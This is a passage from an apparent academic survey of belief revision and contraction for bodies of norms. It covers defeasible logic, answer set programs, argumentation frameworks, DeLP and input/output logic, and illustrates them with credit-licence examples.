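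Governatori and colleagues point out that an operator that records its changes could undo them and so satisfy recovery. Satisfying recovery would not always be an improvement, because it would restore the belief that the licence is genuine even when the permission rests on an agency agreement.

The rule-adding operators do restore every conclusion. Expansion adds a rule ⇒ p that beats the earlier defeater, so the theory again proves p and refutes its opposite. No rule for any other literal has changed, so the other conclusions return too. But the theory may now give different results if the facts change. Contracting and then expanding the credit theory by *creditActivity* leaves an unconditional permission to lend. The licensed trader's position is the same as before, but a trader who becomes insolvent may now carry on lending. Recovery still holds because it compares conclusions under only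 one set of facts.

### Contracting by a conjunction

Conjunctive overlap requires that whatever survives giving up a, and also survives giving up b, survives giving up "a and b". Governatori and colleagues test it on a theory with six pairs of conflicting rules, where the left-hand rule in each pair is stronger:

```
⇒ a  >  ⇒ ¬a      a ⇒ c  >  ⇒ ¬c      c ⇒ ¬p  >  ⇒ p
⇒ b  >  ⇒ ¬b      b ⇒ d  >  ⇒ ¬d      d ⇒ ¬p  >  ⇒ p
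```

| Contract by | Literals proved afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | a, b, c, d, ¬p |
| a | b, ¬c, d, ¬p |
| b | a, c, ¬d, ¬p |
| Both | ¬c, ¬d, p |

The conclusion ¬p has two supports. Removing either one leaves ¬p provable, but removing both makes the theory prove p. This violates conjunctive overlap. It also violates conjunctive inclusion, because the conclusions that remain after removing both supports are not a subset of those that remain after removing either one alone.

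However, AGM contraction by the conjunction "a and b" requires removing only at least one of the two literals, not both. An operator that carries out one of the two single contractions satisfies overlap, because its result contains everything the two have in common. The example tests the simultaneous removal of several beliefs, which *Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation* (2025) treats as a separate operation. That paper combines several plausibility orderings into one that preserves every conditional belief common to the originals. In the example, there is no such guarantee for the unconditional belief ¬p.

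The rule-adding operator does aim to remove at least one literal, and it still violates overlap. In the earlier example, a licence allowed its holder to lend and to take deposits. Suppose that either activity also brings the trader under supervision:

```
lend ⇒ supervised        deposits ⇒ supervised
```

After contraction by either permission alone, *supervised* is still provable from the other. Contraction by both together makes both permissions unprovable, as before, so *supervised* is no longer provable either.

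### The Levi and Harper identities

According to the Levi identity, revising by p is the same as contracting by ¬p and then expanding by p. Governatori and colleagues' counterexample has no priorities at first:

```
⇒ a     a ⇒ p     ⇒ ¬a     ⇒ ¬p
⇒ b     b ⇒ p     ⇒ ¬b
```

Neither a nor b is provable, so the theory proves ¬p.

1. Revise by p, using a. Ranking ⇒ a above ⇒ ¬a and a ⇒ p above ⇒ ¬p gives {a, p}.
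2. Start again and contract by ¬p, using b. Ranking ⇒ b above ⇒ ¬b makes b ⇒ p applicable, so it blocks ⇒ ¬p. The theory now proves only b.
3. Expand by p. Ranking b ⇒ p above ⇒ ¬p gives {b, p}.

The results differ because the direct revision used a and the indirect one used b. If the contraction had also used a, the results would have been the same. The same problem can arise in classical logic, where a contraction and a revision chosen independently can each satisfy the AGM postulates and still violate the identity. The identity holds in AGM because one operation is defined in terms of the other.

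Superexpansion and subexpansion fail for the same reason. In another example, b supports both p and q, while a supports only p. Revising by p and q together uses b, but revising by p first uses a and then needs a different argument for q. AGM prevents this by ranking the options transitively, and priority revision so far has no counterpart.

The Harper identity fails more seriously. It makes contraction by p keep exactly what K shares with its revision by ¬p. Since that is always part of K, any operator that violates inclusion also violates this identity. In the counterexample, q follows from p and also from ¬p:

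```
r1: ⇒ p       r2: p ⇒ q       r3: ⇒ ¬q
r4: ⇒ ¬p      r5: ¬p ⇒ q      r1 > r4,  r2 > r3,  r5 > r3
```

The theory proves p and q. Revising it by ¬p replaces r1 > r4 with r4 > r1 and gives {¬p, q}. Both theories prove q, so by the identity q should survive contraction by p. But contraction removes r1 > r4, and then neither p nor ¬p is provable. Neither r2 nor r5 applies, so r3 is unopposed and the theory proves ¬q.

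Suppose p means that a licence is valid and q that the trader must keep records. Records are compulsory whether or not the licence is valid, but once its validity is in doubt, it follows from the theory that the trader need not keep any. Reasoning by cases would preserve q, but defeasible logic doesn't support it, because a rule applies only when its own conditions are provable. This failure reveals a weakness in the logic, which an operator could repair only by also protecting q.

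### Satisfying every postulate

Governatori and Rotolo define a contraction that satisfies all the AGM postulates, and then reject it. It works on the theory's conclusions:

1. Compute the extension of the theory, and delete the unwanted literal from the conclusions that the theory proves.
2. Discard the old facts, rules and priorities.
3. For each remaining defeasible conclusion p, write a new rule ⇒ p, and for each strict one, → p. Give refuted literals no rule, and give undecided literals a loop such as p ⇒ p.

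The new theory has exactly the reduced extension. Its conclusions no longer depend on one another, so removing one does not add or remove any others. The inclusion and recovery postulates follow easily.

In the tax example, withdrawing the fact that Nino had a high income left a rule that made everyone pay the top rate. The credit theory has a similar problem. Suppose the trader is licensed and insolvent, and we contract by *banned*. The prohibition on lending followed from the ban, but it stays, as the rule ⇒ ¬*creditActivity*, because it was also in the extension. The exception for licence holders is gone, so nobody may lend, even with a licence.

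Governatori and Rotolo show that a repair which also removes everything that follows from the unwanted conclusion can remove too much. With the fact a and the rules a ⇒ b, b ⇒ c and a ⇒ c, removing b and its consequences also removes c, although a ⇒ c supports c independently of b.

The postulates permit all this because they concern only the conclusions drawn from one set of facts. Norms also apply to other cases, where the regenerated theory leads to very different conclusions.

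### Revising logic programs

A different response is to keep the postulates but apply them to more than a theory's current conclusions. *A General Approach to Belief Change in Answer Set Programming* (Delgrande, Schaub and colleagues, 2009) does this for logic programs, which contain rules such as *lend* ← *licence*, not *insolvent*. The last condition holds if the program doesn't derive *insolvent*.

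The possible outcomes of a program are its *answer sets*. To test whether a set of atoms Y is an answer set, we assume that exactly the atoms in Y are true. We then delete every rule with a "not" condition that Y violates, and drop the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. Y is an answer set if it satisfies the reduced program and no smaller set does.

Two programs can have the same answer sets and still respond differently to new rules:

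```
Program 1:   p or q
Program 2:   p ← not q        q ← not p
```

Both programs have the answer sets {p} and {q}. After we add p ← q and q ← p to each, the first has the single answer set {p, q} and the second has none.

Delgrande and colleagues therefore identify a program's content with its *SE models*. An SE model is a pair (X, Y) with X ⊆ Y, where Y satisfies the program and X satisfies the reduced program that results from assuming Y. For example, (∅, {p, q}) is an SE model of Program 2 but not of Program 1. Two programs have the same SE models exactly when they have the same answer sets whatever rules one adds to both. Adding rules can only eliminate SE models, so the logic is monotonic at this level and methods from classical revision can be used.

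To revise P by Q, the operator keeps the SE models of Q that are closest to those of P. It first chooses the closest sets Y, then the closest pairs (X, Y) for those sets. Choosing pairs in one step could leave a collection that isn't the set of SE models of any program.

Closeness can be measured by counting atoms or by comparing sets. Suppose P contains the facts p, q and r, and Q allows only {p} or {q, r}. Moving to {p} gives up q and r, while moving to {q, r} gives up only p. Counting atoms therefore selects {q, r}. Comparing sets keeps both options, because neither set of lost facts contains the other.

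The counting operator satisfies all six adapted revision postulates, and the set-based one satisfies the first five. But Delgrande and colleagues prefer the set-based operator, because nothing in the program indicates that q and r together matter more than p. Redrafting the program to split p into three atoms would reverse the counting operator's choice. *Characterization of Logic Program Revision as an Extension of Propositional Revision* (2015) later described the whole class of operators that satisfy the adapted postulates.

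One drawback of the approach is that the postulates hold for SE models but not for the conclusions that people act on. If a program contains the fact *licence* and the lending rule above, revising it by *insolvent* only adds the new fact, because the old and new information have SE models in common. The operator removes nothing from the program, but the permission to lend disappears. Revising Program 2 by p ← q and q ← p also only adds the rules, and the resulting program has no answer set. The revision still satisfies the consistency postulate, which requires only that SE models exist.

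The operator also returns a set of SE models, and one must then construct a new program from them. Like the regenerated defeasible theory, that program need not resemble the enacted rules, but it does preserve how the revised content responds to further rules. Checking whether a revised program entails another program is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which is believed to be harder than NP-complete. Classical revision is equally hard, but computing a defeasible theory's extension takes only linear time. Delgrande and colleagues do not develop contraction, the operation closest to repeal.

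### Revising defeasible conditionals

In *Rational Defeasible Belief Change*, Casini, Meyer and Varzinczak revise sets of conditionals written α |∼ β, meaning "typically, if α then β". They rank possible situations from most to least typical, and α |∼ β holds when the most typical α-situations all satisfy β. Situations the agent considers impossible come last and are ranked among themselves, so that a revision can readmit the most plausible of them.

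Most of the adapted AGM postulates restrict only the *classical* beliefs, those true in every situation the agent considers possible. Applying them to all conditionals wouldn't work. For example, an agent who believes that things are typically not p may learn that they are typically p. The agent can accept this without ruling out or readmitting any situation, so vacuity would require keeping the old belief alongside the new one.

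Suppose an agent ranks traders as in the middle column, and then learns that insolvent traders typically may not lend. The last column gives one possible result:

| Rank | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (most typical) | Solvent, may lend | Solvent, may lend |
| 1 | Insolvent, may lend | Insolvent, may not lend |
| 2 | Insolvent, may not lend | Insolvent, may lend |
| 3 | Solvent, may not lend | Solvent, may not lend |

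The agent still believes that traders typically may lend, but has learned an exception. All four situations remain possible, so no classical belief has changed.

Contraction can similarly turn a strict rule into a defeasible one. If the agent gives up the belief that all traders may lend, a further postulate called *defeasibility* requires the agent to keep the belief that traders typically may lend. Casini and colleagues' example of a contraction operator satisfies this postulate, which suits a lawmaker who wants to allow exceptions without abolishing the rule.

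But inclusion still fails for the defeasible beliefs. If the agent starts again from the middle column and gives up the belief that traders typically may lend, the contraction operator adds the most plausible counterexample, an insolvent trader who may not lend, to the most typical situations. The agent then believes that insolvent traders typically may not lend, although it previously believed the opposite. The adapted postulate permits this because no classical belief was added.

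The classical postulates also put few constraints on defeasible beliefs. Revising by a conditional the agent already accepts can add unrelated conditionals. Casini and colleagues therefore add postulates for repeated revision, which keep the relative order of many situations fixed.

Recovery holds for every such contraction if expansion is defined suitably. The Levi and Harper identities hold for the classical beliefs when the input is classical. For the full set of conditionals, the Levi identity holds only if revision by α |∼ β is also required to make α possible, and the Harper identity fails even with that requirement.

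The ranking creates another problem for norms. Suppose that licence holders typically may lend and that insolvent licence holders typically may not. If some of the most typical licence holders were insolvent, they would also be the most typical insolvent licence holders, so they would be both permitted and not permitted to lend. The ranking therefore implies that licence holders are typically solvent. A legislature that writes an exception for insolvency makes no such claim, and the exception would be just as valid if most licence holders were insolvent.

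### What the failures count against

Governatori and colleagues conclude that the AGM postulates are inappropriate for non-monotonic reasoning, and they doubt that any single set could replace them, because non-monotonic logics differ too much. Their conclusion about the AGM postulates seems right for inclusion. Removing an exception is supposed to let the general rule apply again, so an operator that satisfied inclusion by preventing this would defeat the purpose of having exceptions.

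It is less convincing for the other failures. When priority revision violates the Levi identity or the supplementary revision postulates, the operator is incomplete, because it has no consistent method of choosing between rankings. The rule-adding operator is at fault when it removes both permissions although the legislature objected only to the combination.

For bodies of norms, a more useful postulate would compare verdicts across sets of facts. For example, a change meant for insolvent licence holders should not alter the verdict for anyone else. The narrower rule for insolvent licence holders meets this condition, but the unconditional rule that expansion adds does not. AGM cannot express this difference because a belief set does not separate the rules from the facts of the case.

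## Changing argumentation frameworks and the rules behind them

A belief set contains only a theory's conclusions, while formal argumentation also represents the reasons for them. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung defined an *argumentation framework* as a set of arguments and a relation specifying which arguments attack which. He left open what the arguments contain. Every defeasible theory generates such a framework, so one can change a body of norms by changing either the attacks or the rules that produce them, and the results can be quite different.

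### From rules to arguments

Di Florio and colleagues translate argumentation theories, which contain only facts, defeasible rules and priorities. Every fact is an argument. Given an argument for each condition of a rule, adding the rule produces a larger argument for the rule's conclusion. The arguments it incorporates are its *subarguments*. The case of the licensed but insolvent trader yields six arguments:

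| Argument | Built from | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | s1 | ¬creditActivity |
| A1 | a fact | insolvent |
| A2 | a fact | creditLicence |
| A3 | A1 and s5 | banned |
| A4 | A3 and s4 | ¬creditActivity |
| A5 | A2 and s2 | creditActivity |

(Di Florio and colleagues omit A0 from their own list, but s1 has no conditions and so always produces an argument.)

One argument attacks another if its conclusion is the opposite of the conclusion of the other argument or of one of that argument's subarguments. Priorities cancel some of these attacks. Di Florio and colleagues suggest keeping an attack only when the attacker's last rule is stronger than the target's. This goes wrong when the two rules are unranked. If the legislator had forgotten to rank s4 above s2, A4 and A5 would not attack each other, so both would stand and lending would be both permitted and forbidden. An attack should fail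 only when the target's last rule is stronger. With the original priorities, the only remaining attacks are A4 on A5 and A5 on A0.

Finding the justified arguments takes two definitions. A set S *undercuts* an argument X if some argument B attacks a proper subargument of X, meaning an intermediate step and not X's final conclusion, and S contains all the proper subarguments of B. B itself need not be in S. An argument is *acceptable* relative to S if S undercuts everything that attacks it. We start with the empty set and keep collecting acceptable arguments until no more turn up:

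1. Nothing attacks A1, A2, A3 or A4, so all four are acceptable immediately.
2. A5 would be acceptable only if the set undercut A4, but nothing opposes A4's intermediate steps, the insolvency and the ban.
3. A0 would be acceptable only if the set undercut A5, whose only intermediate step is a fact. The process stops with A1 to A4.

An argument is *rejected* if one of its subarguments is rejected, or if it has an attacker whose proper subarguments are all justified. A5 is rejected because of A4, and A0 because of A5.

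A literal has +∂ in defeasible logic when it is the conclusion of some justified argument, and −∂ when every argument for it is rejected. Here this gives +∂¬creditActivity and −∂creditActivity, the same result as the proof conditions. Rejecting A0 does not change this, because A4 has the same conclusion.

The match is exact for theories without priorities, but building priorities into the attacks loses team defeat. In the platypus example, the monotreme argument does not outrank the bill argument, and the fur argument does not outrank the egg argument. Neither argument that the platypus is a mammal is therefore justified, although defeasible logic proves that it is one. To preserve team defeat, one can first use Maher's algorithm to rewrite the theory as one without priorities, then build the arguments from the rewritten rules.

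### How doubt spreads in Dung's semantics

Dung's *grounded* semantics also collects arguments in stages, but with a different test. An argument is acceptable relative to S if each of its attackers is attacked by an argument in S. A4 defends A0 by attacking A5, so the grounded extension (here a set of arguments) contains A0 as well as A1 to A4, and the verdict on lending is the same.

Defeasible logic and the grounded semantics can reach different verdicts when an intermediate step is in doubt. Suppose the licensed, insolvent trader has settled with the creditors, and a rule that settling prevents a ban is unranked against s5. In defeasible logic, the argument against the ban undercuts A4 because it rests only on a fact, even though it isn't justified either. A5 is therefore justified and the trader may lend. In the grounded semantics, only an argument that already belongs to S can defend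 A5. The argument against the ban never enters S, because the argument for the ban attacks it in return, so neither the permission nor the prohibition is accepted.

Logicians call the first behaviour *ambiguity blocking* and the second *ambiguity propagating*. *Argumentation semantics for defeasible logic*, by Governatori, Maher and colleagues, gives a Dung-like semantics for one defeasible logic of each kind. Blocking seems right if the regulator has to establish a ban before relying on it. With either behaviour, a result about changing Dung's frameworks need not hold for defeasible logic.

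### Adding arguments to reach a goal

The work on change uses several semantics besides the grounded one. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another, and *admissible* if it also attacks every attacker of its members. *Preferred* extensions are the largest admissible sets. *Stable* extensions are conflict-free sets that attack every argument outside them. *Complete* extensions are admissible sets that contain every argument they defend, and the smallest of them is the grounded extension.

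The choice of semantics determines whether any change is necessary. Suppose a and b attack each other, both attack c, and c attacks d. The stable extensions are {a, d} and {b, d}, so d belongs to both, but the grounded extension is empty. Coste-Marquis, Konieczny and colleagues point out in *On the Revision of Argumentation Systems* (2014) that someone who wants d accepted may therefore need to make a change under one semantics but not under another.

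*Enforcement* means adding arguments and attacks until a chosen set of arguments is accepted. To enforce A5, we can add an argument n that attacks A4. The grounded extension then contains n and A5, but no longer contains A4 or A0. If the attacks between existing arguments stay fixed, no addition can enforce A4 and A5 together, because A4 attacks A5. Coste-Marquis and colleagues report that Baumann (2012) established bounds on the number of modifications enforcement requires, and that these bounds depend on the semantics and the kinds of change allowed.

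*Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014) examines how adding a given argument affects the extensions. It concludes that a comparison with AGM is not appropriate. The input to an AGM revision is a sentence that must be believed afterwards, whereas a new argument may be defeated.

Enforcement also depends on finding a suitable new argument. Coste-Marquis and colleagues observe that in a long public debate about taxes, experts have usually made all the arguments already. A politician who wants a different outcome will probably try to persuade people that one existing argument does not defeat another. Their operators therefore keep the arguments fixed and change only the attacks.

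### Changing the attacks

In this approach, the new information is a formula about which arguments to accept, such as "a, and not both b and c". The revision operator first selects the sets of arguments that satisfy the formula and are closest to the current extensions, then constructs frameworks that have exactly those sets as their extensions. The aim is to change the status of as few arguments as possible, even if that means changing more attacks.

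Coste-Marquis and colleagues adapt six revision postulates to argumentation frameworks and prove a representation theorem. An operator satisfies the postulates exactly when it ranks all sets of arguments, with the current extensions tied for first, and selects the best-ranked sets that satisfy the revision formula. One such ranking is based on the number of arguments on which two sets differ.

Their smallest example has three arguments and no attacks. We can read it as a dispute about the partners Ann and Ben:

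- a: the register indicates that Ann held the licence.
- b: a letter indicates that Ben held it.
- c: the business needed a licence that year.

The only stable extension is {a, b, c}. We then learn that exactly one of a and b can stand. Four sets satisfy this condition: {a}, {b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. The last two differ from {a, b, c} by one argument and the others by two, so the operator selects {a, c} and {b, c}. There are two obvious ways to construct the result:

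- a single framework in which a and b attack each other, which has both sets as stable extensions
- a pair of frameworks, one in which a attacks b and one in which b attacks a

Under the definition given by Coste-Marquis and colleagues, minimising the change in attacks and minimising the number of frameworks both select the single framework. The definition adds up the changed attacks over all the frameworks in the result, which comes to two for both the pair and the single framework, and then breaks the tie in favour of fewer frameworks. Coste-Marquis and colleagues mistakenly say that minimising the change in attacks produces the pair, which would be true if the measure were the largest change to any one framework.

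A second family of operators works with *labellings*, which mark each argument as in, out or undecided. An argument is out when an accepted argument attacks it. If an argument says that lending is permitted, marking it out can mean that lending is prohibited, while marking it undecided can leave the question open. The operator's weights determine which label the argument gets. In one example, the task is to reject two accepted arguments. With a penalty weight of 1 for moving an argument from in to out and 9 for moving it from in to undecided, the arguments end up out. Swapping the weights leaves them undecided.

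*Using Enthymemes to Fill the Gap between Logical Argumentation and Revision* (2016) gives a method for people who care more about the attacks than about the arguments' status. The method encodes the framework and its semantics as one propositional formula, with a variable for each attack and each accepted argument. It then applies an ordinary revision operator and decodes the result. A variant gives priority to keeping the attacks.

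### Sets of extensions that no framework has

Suppose the new information about Ann and Ben is only that a, b and c cannot all stand. The closest sets are now {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. In *An Extension-Based Approach to Belief Revision in Abstract Argumentation*, Diller, Haret and colleagues (2018) use this example to show that the closest sets may not be the extensions of any framework.

If {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} were all stable extensions, a or b would have to attack c, because {a, b} is stable. But neither can attack c, because each belongs to an extension with c. If the three pairs were all preferred extensions, they would all be admissible. Then none of the three arguments could attack another, and each would be defended, so {a, b, c} would be a larger admissible set and the pairs would not be maximal. Adding further arguments to the framework doesn't change either result.

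Diller and colleagues use an exact test for stable semantics. A framework with a given set of extensions exists if and only if two conditions hold:

1. No extension contains another.
2. Whenever an extension leaves out an argument that occurs in some other extension, it contains an argument that never occurs together with the omitted one.

The three pairs violate the second condition, because {a, b} leaves out c, which occurs with a in one pair and with b in another.

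Coste-Marquis and colleagues avoid the problem by returning several frameworks, one for each pair if necessary, so the result can contain exponentially many. Diller and colleagues object that when information keeps arriving, the next revision needs a single framework to start from.

They therefore restrict the rankings. A ranking is *compliant* if, for every consistent formula, the best sets satisfying it together make up the extensions of some framework. A revision operator that returns a single framework satisfies the six postulates exactly when it comes from a compliant ranking. For the example with three arguments, Diller and colleagues give a compliant ranking that places {a}, {b} and {c} directly below {a, b, c}. Revising by "not all three" then returns those three sets, which are the extensions of a framework where all the arguments attack one another. This gives up two arguments when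 one would have been enough. The ranking only illustrates that compliance is possible, and they also construct compliant operators based on distance. But no compliant ranking lets a single framework treat the three pairs equally without including or excluding something that the distances do not justify.

The difficulty does not arise for stable and preferred semantics if the new information is itself a framework. The result is a selection from that framework's extensions, and any non-empty selection from them is the full set of extensions of some framework. The usual distance-based operator works unchanged, although the representation theorem needs one more postulate.

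The result for complete semantics is worse. Diller and colleagues show that no operator returning a single framework satisfies all the postulates. For example, if a framework has only two arguments, a and b, which attack each other, its complete extensions are ∅, {a} and {b}. If we then learn "a or b", the vacuity postulate requires the revised framework to have exactly {a} and {b} as its complete extensions, because these are the current extensions that satisfy the formula. No framework can have exactly these two, because every framework has a smallest complete extension contained in all the others, and neither {a} nor {b} contains the other.

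A defeasible theory produces only one set of justified arguments, so its conclusions cannot represent several alternatives. If the conflict between a and b is unresolved, the theory would prove that the business needed a licence and refute both partners' claims, losing the information that one of the claims is correct.

### Frameworks that agree only for now

Two argumentation frameworks with the same extensions can change differently when an argument is added. Suppose we want to revise a framework with arguments a, b and c so that {a, c} is its only extension. We can have either a or c attack b. If someone later adds an argument n that attacks a, the only extension becomes {n, b, c} in the first case and {n, c} in the second.

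Two argumentation frameworks are *strongly equivalent* if they have the same extensions as each other whatever one adds to both. SE models capture the same kind of equivalence for logic programs. Baumann (2020) explains in *On the Existence of Characterization Logics and Fundamental Properties of Argumentation Semantics* that one can decide whether frameworks are strongly equivalent just by inspecting their arguments and attacks.

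Baumann and Brewka's *AGM Meets Abstract Argumentation* (2015) bases expansion and revision on this stronger notion of content. They defined a family of monotonic *Dung logics* in which two frameworks have the same models exactly when they are strongly equivalent. Expanding one framework by another means finding a framework whose models are those the two share. They proved that suitable expansion operators exist, which isn't obvious. For revision, they showed that the standard method of choosing the closest models fails, and gave an operator that satisfies all the adapted postulates for one Dung logic.

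Baumann and Linker (2019), in *AGM Meets Abstract Argumentation*, turned to contraction, where recovery is an obvious problem. Suppose we treat a framework's content as its list of arguments and attacks, and expansion as merging two lists. Contracting the credit framework by the argument A5 has to delete A5 and both attacks it takes part in, because an attack needs two arguments. Adding A5 back then restores the argument without its attacks, so the framework would accept A4 and A5 together, and lending would be both forbidden and permitted. Under these assumptions, recovery fails for every argument that attacks another or is attacked by one, as long as contraction removes the argument and adds nothing.

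The same failure is milder when we change the rules. If we delete s2 and its priorities and later add back only s2, it conflicts with s1 and s4 again because its conclusion is opposed to theirs. Only the ranking is missing, so the theory refutes both verdicts instead of accepting both.

Frameworks also allow removals that have no direct counterpart in a belief set. Baumann and Brewka (2019), in *Extension Removal in Abstract Argumentation*, study how to remove an entire extension. They reformulate the postulates for AGM contraction and prove that operators exist in some settings but not in others. Baumann and Berthold, in *Limits and Possibilities of Forgetting in Abstract Argumentation*, find that forgetting several arguments one by one can leave an unnecessarily complicated framework.

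### Removing rules so that a new argument wins

*Dynamics of Knowledge in DeLP through Argument Theory Change* (Moguillansky, Rotstein and colleagues, 2011) changes the rules directly, in defeasible logic programming (DeLP). A DeLP program consists of facts, strict rules and defeasible rules. An argument for a conclusion is a minimal set of defeasible rules that, together with the facts and strict rules, yields the conclusion without producing a contradiction.

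To evaluate an argument, DeLP builds a *dialectical tree* with that argument at the root. Directly below each argument are the arguments that defeat it. An argument with nothing below it is undefeated. Any other argument is defeated if at least one argument directly below it is undefeated. If the root is undefeated, its conclusion is *warranted*.

*Argument Theory Change* revises a program by a new argument. It adds the argument, builds the tree with that argument at the root, and then deletes rules from interfering arguments until the root is undefeated. This reverses the order of the Levi identity. It has to, because the interfering arguments can be identified only after the new one is added. Until the rules are deleted, the program simply contains a new argument that may be defeated.

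Deletion resembles kernel contraction because an argument is a minimal set of rules, so deleting any one of them destroys it. But the same rule may occur in other arguments, including one that countered another attacker, so one deletion can make another necessary.

Suppose an insolvent trader has no licence, but a court has approved a plan to repay the creditors. The legislature adds a new rule, which beats the general prohibition but is unranked against s4:

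```
s8: courtPlan ⇒ creditActivity      s8 > s1
```

The argument from s8 cannot win because of A4. Deleting s4 or s5 would remove A4. Deleting s5 would also remove the conclusion that the trader is banned, so deleting s4 changes less in this case. But either deletion would allow every insolvent licence holder to lend, with or without a repayment plan. Ranking s8 above s4 instead would limit the change to traders with a plan. Argument Theory Change guarantees that the new argument wins, but not that the change is limited in this way.

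Moguillansky and colleagues suggest lawmaking as an application, because a legislature has to change the law while leaving many existing conflicts unresolved. Their example is Article 161 of Argentina's 2009 broadcasting law, which gave media monopolies one year to dispose of part of their assets. Some companies warned that they would have to sell very cheaply, which raised a conflict with the constitution's protection of private property (Article 17). An operator could identify which articles to repeal so that the new law prevails, but it should not select the constitution unless the legislature means to reform it. If no lesser law can be repealed to resolve the conflict, Moguillansky and colleagues conclude that the legislature must modify the new law. The operator doesn't determine how to reword it, which is likely to be the harder part.

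The paper concentrates on success and minimal change and gives no representation theorem.

### Counting the effects of a change

Argument Theory Change works only by adding and removing arguments. *Argument Revision* (Snaith and Reed, 2016) also allows an argument to remain but lose its force. It uses ASPIC+, a general system for building arguments from premises and rules. The premises include axioms, which nobody can attack, ordinary premises, which an attack can defeat depending on preferences, and assumptions, which any attack defeats. The system also specifies which statements are contrary to which. A revision can change the premises, the rules, the preferences or the contraries.

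Snaith and Reed propose postulates modelled on the basic AGM ones, but they choose between possible changes by measuring the effects on the system instead of relying on a prior ranking such as epistemic entrenchment. A simple count of this kind can be applied to the credit theory. Suppose we want the theory no longer to forbid lending by the licensed, insolvent trader:

| Change | Arguments lost | Conclusions lost | Conclusions gained |
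|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the premise *insolvent* | A1, A3, A4 | insolvent, banned, ¬creditActivity | creditActivity |
| Delete s5 | A3, A4 | banned, ¬creditActivity | creditActivity |
| Delete s4 | A4 | ¬creditActivity | creditActivity |
| Drop s4 > s2 | None | ¬creditActivity | None |

By this count, dropping the priority is the smallest change and withdrawing the premise is the largest. For a body of norms, this order seems backwards, because withdrawing the premise affects one trader, while the other three changes affect every banned or insolvent licence holder.

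The counts make more sense in a dialogue, the application Snaith and Reed have in mind. A participant who wants to retract a commitment or lie about one has to know what else must change to keep their story coherent. A trader who denies being insolvent must also stop relying on anything that follows from insolvency. A trader who disputes s4 can still admit the insolvency and the ban.

### Changes that no rule can produce

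A small change in the rules can change the framework greatly. Suppose ten conclusions, p1 to p10, form a chain. Two rules without conditions support p1, and two rules lead from each conclusion to the next. These 20 rules generate 1,024 different arguments for p10, because the number doubles at every step. Adding a third rule from p9 to p10 creates 512 more. Adding the rule ⇒ ¬p1 creates one argument, but without a priority it attacks all 2,046 arguments in the chain, since each depends on p1. An operator that minimises changes to arguments or attacks would avoid both additions, though a legislature would regard each as a single amendment.

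Conversely, a small change in the framework may be impossible to produce by changing the rules. The credit framework has the stable extension {A0, A1, A2, A3, A4}. If we revise it to accept A5, using the ranking that counts differences between sets, the closest set adds A5, which means deleting both attacks. A5 then permits lending, while A0 and A4 forbid it. No defeasible theory containing these six arguments generates that framework, because opposed conclusions always produce an attack in at least one direction.

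Rejecting the ban causes a different problem. The closest set without A3 is {A0, A1, A2, A4}, which still contains A4, although A4 relies on the ban to forbid lending. The framework represents A3 and A4 only as separate arguments, so the operator has no information that A4 depends on A3.

Wallner's *Structural Constraints for Dynamic Operators in Abstract Argumentation* identifies this loss of dependencies as a barrier for operators that modify frameworks, and proposes constraints to restore the missing information. *Using Enthymemes to Fill the Gap between Logical Argumentation and Revision* proposes a different way to connect argumentation and revision, in which arguments may leave some of their premises unstated.

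In the credit example, we can constrain the revision formula so that A4 requires A3 and arguments with opposite conclusions cannot both be accepted. Rejecting A3 now gives {A0, A1, A2}, which is coherent but keeps the general prohibition. Deleting s5 from the theory would instead give {A1, A2, A5}, because without the ban the licence prevails over s1.

The operator selects the prohibition because restoring the permission would change the status of two more arguments. Keeping A0 alongside A5 would require s1 to prevail over s2, and then a credit licence would not permit anyone to lend. Even then, A3 would not be rejected, because none of the six arguments concludes that the trader is not banned. Lifting the ban therefore requires changing the theory first, by deleting s5 or adding a rule against it, and then rebuilding the framework from the new rules.

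## Contracting and revising conditional norms

A legislature often wants to change a norm for everyone it covers, whatever the facts turn out to be. For example, it may want all small firms to stop filing monthly accounts. In input/output logic, which Makinson and van der Torre introduced in 2000, we add and remove these norms themselves.

### Norms as pairs

In input/output logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), read as "if a holds, x is obligatory". Both a and x are ordinary formulas, but the pair is not a formula and is neither true nor false. A set of norms N takes facts as input and returns obligations as output. The simplest version, *simple-minded output*, works in three steps:

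1. Take everything that follows logically from the facts.
2. Collect the content x of every norm (a, x) whose condition a is among these consequences.
3. Add everything that follows logically from the collected contents.

In symbols, out₁(N, a) = Cn(N(Cn(a))), where N(X) contains the contents of all norms whose conditions are in X. The facts don't become obligations, since otherwise whatever happened would be obligatory.

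*Basic output*, out₂, adds reasoning by cases. It considers every complete description of the circumstances that fits the facts, computes the simple-minded output for each, and keeps the obligations they share. Suppose a code contains two norms:

```
(bank, records)       Banks must keep records.
(¬bank, records)      Lenders that are not banks must keep records.
```

One norm may require banks to keep records, and another may require the same of lenders that are not banks. If we don't know whether a lender is a bank, simple-minded output imposes no duty to keep records, because neither condition follows from the facts. Basic output imposes the duty because it exists in both cases. Defeasible logic lost a duty of this kind in the counterexample to the Harper identity.

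Neither version uses an obligation as the condition of a further norm. *Reusable* versions do, so the norms (a, b) and (b, c) together make c obligatory when a holds.

A code N implies the norm (a, x) if x is in its output for a, and out(N) is the set of all norms that N implies. We can therefore contract either the list N or the closed set out(N).

### Deleting norms from a list

In *AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules*, Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2016) found that results about belief bases generally carry over to lists of norms. Kernel contraction works on listed norms as it does on listed sentences, and two of Hansson's representation theorems for belief bases still hold.

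In *Normative Change*, Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022) apply the method to a dispute about mobile phones. Police with a search order may access property but may not access communications without an interception order. Stored text messages count as communications, but they also count as data, which counts as property. An officer who has only a search order is therefore both permitted to read the messages and obliged not to.

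Deleting any one of five norms removes the conflict. These are the three definitions, the power to search property and the ban on accessing communications. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice treated stored messages as communications in 2014 and as data in 2016, in effect deleting a different definition each time. Deleting the search power or the ban would have affected far more than phones. The method lists the options, but the choice depends on how much weight a court gives to freedom of communication.

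### Why recovery can fail

Closed sets of norms are more troublesome. Boella and colleagues proved that the basic AGM contraction postulates are jointly consistent for basic output but not for simple-minded output. The problem is recovery, and one norm is enough to show it:

```
(licence, monthly)            Licence holders must file monthly accounts.
```

This norm implies a narrower one:

```
(licence ∧ small, monthly)    Small licence holders must file monthly accounts.
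```

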